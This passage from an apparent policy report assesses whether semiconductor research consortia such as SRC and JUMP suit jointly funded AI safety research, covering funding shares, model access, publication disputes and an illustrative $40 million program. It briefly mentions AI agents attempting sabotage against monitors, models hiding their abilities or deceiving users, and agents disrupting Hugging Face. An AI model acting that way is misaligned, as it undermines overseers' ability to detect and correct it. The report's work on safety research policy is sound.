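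This did not satisfy the program's critics. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in *Nature* in May 2019 that Amazon still had ways to promote projects that suited it, and that NSF was lending the company the credibility of its review process. Amazon was selling face recognition software at the time, so it had a direct interest in how researchers defined and measured fairness. Benkler also saw a wider harm, since public research is supposed to counterbalance research that companies pay for.

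NSF's promise answered part of this criticism, since Amazon could not reject a proposal for criticizing its products if it did not select grants. But even without a vote on the awards, a sponsor can influence research by helping to choose the topic of a call for proposals, and professors may avoid offending a company that could fund or hire their students. The dispute did not establish that Amazon had distorted any project, and such evidence would be hard to find because there is no record of proposals that researchers decided not to write.

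The same distinction applies to OpenAI's promise not to influence project selection in the Alignment Project. Such a promise is most convincing when someone else has already written the priorities, as AISI had before OpenAI joined. It would mean less in a later round if OpenAI had helped revise them.

NSF and Amazon made their last group of awards in 2022 and do not appear to have renewed the program.

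NSF began its second program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023 with a planned budget of $20 million. Its partners were two linked philanthropies, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, rather than companies. The program paid for research on whether systems that learn from data remain safe in conditions that were absent from their training. For example, a self-driving car might drive well on ordinary roads but misread a flooded one. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in grants in October 2023.

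Philanthropic money avoided Amazon's conflict of interest, since the donors had no AI products for the researchers to criticize. Philanthropies can still influence the research, because they also have views about which risks deserve attention. They also offer less practical help, since a foundation can't give a university access to a frontier model or put a safety method into a product.

### A company fund without a government partner

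The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The four companies and several philanthropic donors initially promised more than $10 million, mainly for independent researchers who test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The Forum planned an advisory committee of outside specialists, company experts and people experienced in grantmaking. No government pays into the fund, so no public agency has a formal say over its priorities.

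### The programs compared

Only the Alignment Project and the fairness program combine public money with money from AI companies. The other two each lack one side.

| | Alignment Project | NSF and Amazon | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2025 | 2019 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Total budget | £27M | Up to $20M | $20M planned | Over $10M at the start |
| Companies pay | OpenAI £5.6M; AWS up to £5M in credits; Anthropic and Microsoft undisclosed | Up to $10M | Nothing | Part |
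| Governments pay | Canada up to $1M; UK and Australia undisclosed | Up to $10M | Part | Nothing |
| Who chooses grants | Selection board led by AISI; funders may also score applications | NSF | NSF | The fund, with an advisory committee that includes company experts |
| Award length | 4–6 months if AISI pays directly, otherwise 6–24 months | Up to three years | – | – |
| Computing and models | Cloud and programming-interface credits | – | – | – |
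| Companies' duty to respond to results | None stated | None stated | No company partner | None stated |

NSF and Amazon, which funded the oldest of these programs, announced at the outset that they would commit equal amounts. Most partners in the Alignment Project, the newest and largest program, have not disclosed how much they committed.

The Alignment Project's partners include no US agency or European Union body. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that DARPA, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US counterpart of AISI), lead a program on understanding and controlling AI systems. The recommendation did not include cost sharing by AI companies.

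### Proposals for a research consortium

The best-known proposals for larger joint efforts take their model from physics, not from SRC or Sematech. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) suggested an international "AI Safety Project" similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They argued that the world invests too little in safety research because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, and that researchers outside the leading companies lack the computing power and model access they need, both of which a joint project could supply.

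A consortium modeled on SRC would be a looser arrangement than one modeled on CERN, because SRC pays for work in existing university groups rather than running large machines at one site, as CERN does. It would be cheaper to start and easier to close, but researchers would have a frontier model to work on only if the consortium's members agreed to provide one.

A more recent agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), recommends public-private partnerships for investment in AI security. These could include a research consortium, but they could equally mean public support for companies that sell security services. Three contributors work for one such company, Irregular, which tests AI systems for developers and governments. They disclosed that several recommendations, including the partnerships, could expand the market for Irregular's services.

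Ho and colleagues raised two objections to their own proposal. A joint project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, where they can work directly with the models and the people training them. The companies might also refuse to share those models, because a leak could help competitors or give dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them.

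## Whether the design of the chip programs suits AI safety research

The design of the chip programs suits some AI safety research, mainly on problems that every AI company wants solved. It is a poor fit for research that might show that a sponsor's product is unsafe, because the sponsors would help choose the topics and would control access to their models.

The argument for copying the design has five premises:

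1. AI companies share a need for research that no company will pay for by itself.
2. They can share the results without helping a competitor.
3. Universities can do the work.
4. The companies can use the results, and will.
5. Governments have their own reason to pay.

### A shared need without a roadmap

Heat and slow wiring limited every chipmaker's products. A large chipmaker could have afforded a $7 million center by itself, but its competitors would have read the papers and hired some of the students. The first premise therefore held fairly well for chips.

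AI companies also depend on one another's safety. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $6 million in expected losses. No company would gain by developing it alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $2 million, for a net gain of $4 million.

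But AI companies have much more money than this example assumes. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. JUMP's yearly budget of $40 million is 0.03 percent of that. Such a company could fund an entire JUMP-sized program itself if it wanted the research, so its dues to a joint program might pay for work it would have funded anyway.

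Computing power is a tighter limit. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that safety research uses the same chips as serving customers and developing stronger models, so chips used for one are unavailable for the others. A joint program would add more if its members contributed computing time and access to their models as well as money.

The chip companies had also agreed on a roadmap of what they needed. A researcher could look up how fast a signal would have to cross a chip in a given year and judge whether a new kind of wire would be good enough.

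AI safety has lists of research topics but nothing as precise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It includes a glossary because researchers in the field use the same terms in different ways, but it does not present its definitions as better than others.

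It is also harder to set a target for safety than for speed. A company that knows the test can train its model to pass it, so the Singapore paper recommends keeping test materials secure.

A program can work without a roadmap. JUMP began after the chip roadmap had ended, and FCRP's first decade suggests that following a roadmap closely can keep research near the sponsors' existing technology. An AI program could instead publish a short list of problems each year with a test for each, much as SRC asked JUMP 2.0's systems centers for a measurable goal. One goal might be a monitor that catches 95 percent of an AI agent's sabotage attempts and wrongly stops no more than 1 percent of its ordinary actions. An organization outside the member companies would keep the test cases secret.

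### Results that rivals can share

Chip companies could share results safely because the research was so far from the market. SRC estimated that STARnet's technology was at least 10 to 15 years from being commercially viable (HPCwire, 2013). SRC also settled the legal rights in advance. Adam Knapp, who manages JUMP 2.0 for SRC, told Federal News Network that SRC holds the patents on the centers' inventions and lets the sponsors use them for free.

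Some safety research should be even easier to share. The Singapore Consensus calls such subjects "areas of mutual interest" and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Its examples include risk evaluations and standards for managing risk. A company loses little if a competitor's model becomes less willing to help someone build a weapon, and both companies may avoid a backlash against the whole industry.

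Other safety research gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. A training method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more faithfully could prevent accidents, but it would also make the model a better product. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance a model's capabilities, and that it is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. AI companies can also adopt a published method quickly, so they would not have the chip companies' ten years between sharing a result and competing over it.

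Competition law may also discourage cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that companies may avoid working together on safety because they fear an antitrust case, even if that fear is unfounded. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what the law allows. Jointly funding published university research is probably legally safer than agreeing to delay products or adopt the same expensive safeguard. A joint program could therefore let each company decide separately what to adopt. The government partner could also ask the competition authorities for guidance before the first awards.

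### Models and computers that universities don't have

In 1996 universities could not afford modern chip factories either. The Semiconductor Technology Council's *First Annual Report* (1996) recommended that professors study the physics of a new process on campus and then use industrial or national facilities to test whether it would work in volume production.

The gap between universities and companies is wider in AI. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities.

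More research money would not close this gap. Developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so JUMP's whole five-year budget might not have paid for one. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, so a professor who studies a public model may miss a danger that exists only in the stronger internal ones.

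Still, researchers can do much useful work without a frontier model until the final test. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, a public program, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

Companies may refuse to provide a model for that test because anyone who copied its files would have the whole model. The best solution is to let researchers run experiments on the company's own computers and to write the terms of access into each award. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes access in terms of what a researcher can do with the model, what the company discloses about it and how much time the researcher gets. A study of a chatbot's answers might need only a month of ordinary use, while a study of hidden goals might need six months of access to the model's internal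 calculations, a version without safeguards and an engineer's help.

The award should also specify when access starts. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) uses two AI-assisted readings to compare the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI models or computing. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda also received a 25-seat workspace for her research team and asked her university whether they could use it. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automatic acknowledgment. This is a single case, but it shows why a program should track how many teams have started using a model and how long they waited.

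### Five-year awards in a fast-changing field

The computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. At that rate, it would double twelve times during a five-year award, growing about 4,000-fold (2¹² = 4,096). In the 1990s, chipmakers introduced a new generation about every three years, so only one or two would have arrived during an award of the same length.

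Growth in computing is a rough measure of how much the research problem changes, and rising costs may slow that growth. But a student could easily spend five years studying a kind of model that nobody uses by the time she graduates.

JUMP 2.0's horizon of 8 to 12 years is even harder to defend for AI safety. A program starting in 2027 would aim at 2035 to 2039, but Anthropic already warns investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Early work is also more valuable in Gan's model, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage.

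There is still a case for some long-term research. AI companies have their own reasons to study the next model, just as chipmakers paid to develop the next generation of chips. But there may be no strong commercial reason to study whether any test can detect a model that hides its abilities, and that question will remain after today's models are replaced.

A program could meet both needs by funding people separately from projects. It might promise a student five years of salary but approve her experiments for a year or two at a time. She could develop a way to detect deception in one model and then test it on the model's successor. If the method stopped working, that would be an important finding, and she would still have time to investigate why.

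An AI safety program could reallocate project money the way JUMP 2.0 does. Knapp said each center must cut 20 percent of its sponsored work around the third year. Half of the freed money goes to strengthening successful projects and half to new or promising ones. If an AI safety program made the same cut every year, and new projects were as likely to be cut as old ones, about 41 percent of the original projects would remain after four cuts (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

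### Whether companies would use the results

A chipmaker that used a good research result got a faster, cheaper or more power-efficient chip. That was reason enough to adopt the research, though there is little public evidence that member companies did. An AI company that adopts a safety measure may get a slower model, a later release or more customers complaining that the model refuses their requests.

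These costs can be far larger than the cost of the research. Suppose a university develops a monitor that uses a second model to check everything an AI agent does, and this adds 10 percent to the cost of running the agent. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its agents would pay another $100 million a year, two and a half times the $40 million annual budget of a JUMP-sized program. Sharing the cost of the research would do little to change the company's decision about whether to use the monitor.

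The company would also have to worry about competitors that skip the monitor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. thezvi reads the document as evidence that Anthropic will not slow down unless others do, and thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so it may understate what the company would do for safety in practice.

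In one scenario, Gan starts from an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe and moves computing power from customers to safety research. The chance falls to 51 percent, but even with safety research working this well, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. Gan presents these figures as the result of assumptions about risk, not as a forecast.

Safety sometimes helps sales, though. A business will not let an AI agent handle its accounts if the agent might delete them, and Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its finances. Such companies might welcome a monitor that cost 1 percent instead of 10.

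The best available reply is therefore to make the drawbacks of safety methods a research subject. Each project would report how much its method slows a model, how much computing it uses and how many harmless requests it blocks. Professors could then compete to provide the same protection with smaller drawbacks, and every member would gain if they succeeded. Members would also have to report which methods they adopted and why they declined the others.

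Some useful measures will remain expensive. A research program can supply evidence about them, but companies will probably need a law or an agreement with their competitors before they adopt them.

### Why a government would pay

The Pentagon was a future user of the chip research because it wanted better radar, communications and weapons. Knapp described DARPA as a paying member like the companies.

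Governments have a different reason to pay for AI safety. Much of the harm from an accident or an attack would fall on people who never bought the product, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. *AI Security Priorities* makes this case for protecting AI models from theft by hostile states. Companies would be unlikely to adopt the strongest protections soon enough on their own, and reaching the highest security level on a scale developed by the research organization RAND generally takes several years of investment and government help.

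The main objection is that AI companies can afford to pay for safety research themselves. Chemical companies usually pay to make their own factories safe, and a taxpayer might ask why the public should pay 40 percent of the bill for AI companies. A government that funds research alongside companies it regulates may also hesitate to embarrass them. And it may want more powerful AI for its military, which would pull the program away from safety.

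These objections are strongest if public money only makes the companies' research cheaper, and weaker if it gives the government a vote on what the program studies and pays for research the companies would rather not fund. Judging by FCRP, paying a quarter of the cost can be enough to get that vote.

### When the results are bad news for a sponsor

The companies that sponsored the chip programs also used the research, and they learned something useful even when a material failed. Hardly any result could stop them from selling the chips they already made.

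AI safety researchers may find that a sponsor's safeguards fail or that its newest model deceives users. The sponsor would have a strong reason to keep such a finding secret, because it could delay a release or lower the company's share price. The losses could be large, since CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors expect to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion.

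A dispute in October 2026 shows how this can happen. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised that outside evaluators of their models could publish findings independently. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reported that on October 5 the companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

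Anthropic said it let evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed confidential information, did not ask to approve the full text, and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

AI companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who works inside one company could later take its secrets to another. But an outsider may need facts that a company considers secret, such as how it trained a model, to judge the danger. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident in which AI agents disrupted the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The researchers involved said the main findings stayed the same. More than 200 scientists and researchers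 have asked in an open letter for fully independent reviews and protection from retaliation.

These disputes are about contracts to evaluate particular models, and a university grant might have better terms. But a professor who needs the same access would face the same pressure.

The chip programs offer little help here, and their company liaisons could make the problem worse. A student testing a company's model may soften her conclusions if the liaison at her weekly meeting could hire her. At a minimum, an AI program should keep a company's liaisons away from any project that tests that company's products. It should also limit a sponsor's review before publication to security and trade secrets, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and let someone outside the company settle disagreements.

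### Which topics suit joint funding

Corporate sponsors have little reason to interfere with research if the worst it could find is that a method doesn't work. They have more reason to interfere if it could show that they should stop selling something, so the money for that research should come from elsewhere.

| Topic | Worst likely finding for the sponsors | Suitable funding |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper ways to monitor AI agents | The method doesn't work | Joint |
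| Protecting models from theft | Current protections are too weak | Joint |
| General methods for testing dangerous abilities | Existing tests miss something | Joint, with outsiders holding the test cases |
| New designs that could replace today's models | A company's main investment loses value | Mostly independent |
| Tests of a named product's safeguards | The product is unsafe to sell | Independent |
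| Whether companies keep their safety promises | A company broke one | Independent |
| Whether to slow AI development | Companies should delay their products | Independent |

The same team could work under both kinds of funding. A joint program might pay a university to invent a better test for deception, and a government agency could then pay the same university to apply it to a product already on the market. The companies would help improve the test without funding the evaluation of the product.

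Independent money can come from a government, a foundation, or even the companies themselves, if a law sets the amount they pay and they have no say in how it is spent. But a researcher with independent money still needs access to the model. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that provides for independent reviews but contains no clear instructions for carrying them out, RBC-Ukraine reported. Until a law or contract guarantees access, a company can block a study it does not fund by denying the researchers access to its model.

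### An illustrative program at $40 million a year

For illustration, a program with about the same yearly budget as JUMP could get $4 million a year from each of five AI companies, $16 million from a government and $4 million from foundations.

The program would spend $24 million on topics that the companies and the government agree on, and $10 million on topics outside the companies' list. It would spend $4 million on computing and engineers who help run experiments, and $2 million on administration and evaluation. If a project cost about $300,000 a year, as in JUMP 2.0, the program could support about 80 projects on agreed topics and 33 on topics outside the list.

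| Choice | Illustrative rule | Finding about the chip programs |
|---|---|---|
| Funding shares | Companies pay 50 percent, the government 40 percent and foundations 10 percent. The program publishes every payment. | Companies paid 60 percent of JUMP. SRC treats what each member pays as proprietary. |
| Reserve | Government and foundation money pays for $10 million of research outside the companies' list. | FCRP announced no such reserve and stayed mostly within its sponsors' existing technology for much of its first decade. |
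| Selection board | Three company members, three government members and three independent scientists choose by majority. Company members don't vote on the reserve. | A Governing Council chose the chip centers, and its voting rules do not appear to be public. |
| Award length | Students and research staff get up to five years, and projects get one or two. | The sponsors offered up to five years so that students could finish their degrees. |
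| Checkpoint | Each year the board moves 20 percent of the project money. It can't end a project because a sponsor dislikes the results. | JUMP 2.0 cut 20 percent of each center's work once, around the third year. |
| Model access | Each company provides the access named in the award within 30 days, in addition to its cash payment. | The 1996 Council wanted industrial facilities opened to university researchers. |
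| Reports on adoption | A year after a project ends, each company publishes whether it adopted, tested or declined the result, and why. | Public records rarely show which companies used the centers' results. |

The 50 percent limit is mainly symbolic, because the chip programs provide little evidence that a few more percentage points bring much more control. The voting rules matter more, because the government members and independent scientists would hold six of the nine votes and could approve a project that all three company members opposed. A majority could still reject an unusual idea, a risk DARPA raised in 1996 when it argued against requiring consensus. To protect such ideas, each board member could choose one scientifically sound project per round without the others' agreement.

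Publishing the payments would avoid the kind of uncertainty that surrounds JUMP 2.0's total cost and DARPA's share of it. Knapp put the five-year cost at $331 million and declined to state DARPA's part, while SRC's chief executive put the cost at $245 million. If Knapp's figure is right and DARPA still pays $18 million a year, its share is about 27 percent, lower than the other published totals would imply.

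Requiring companies to report on their adoption of the research would have no clear precedent in the chip programs. In its call for JUMP 2.0, SRC listed twelve duties for the universities and none for the member companies, though members may have obligations in contracts that aren't public. In the AI program, a company might report that it had tested a monitor and rejected it because the delay it caused annoyed customers. The next team would then know what to improve. If publishing the reason would help attackers, the company could give the details to the government partner in confidence.

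The companies might refuse these terms. A company that pays $4 million gets access to a program ten times that size, but if the researchers publish everything, a competitor can read the results for free. Chip companies also got patent rights and an early look at the graduates they might hire. An AI program could offer the same patent rights, a vote on the agreed topics and contact with students whose work does not involve the company's own products. It may also need a government to make joining a condition of something else, such as selling to public agencies.

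If one company left, the program would lose 10 percent of its cash, but the reserve would be unaffected because companies don't fund it. Losing access to the company's models could do more damage, since every project that tested them would have to stop. Members could agree at the start that any company that leaves will keep providing access until those projects are finished.
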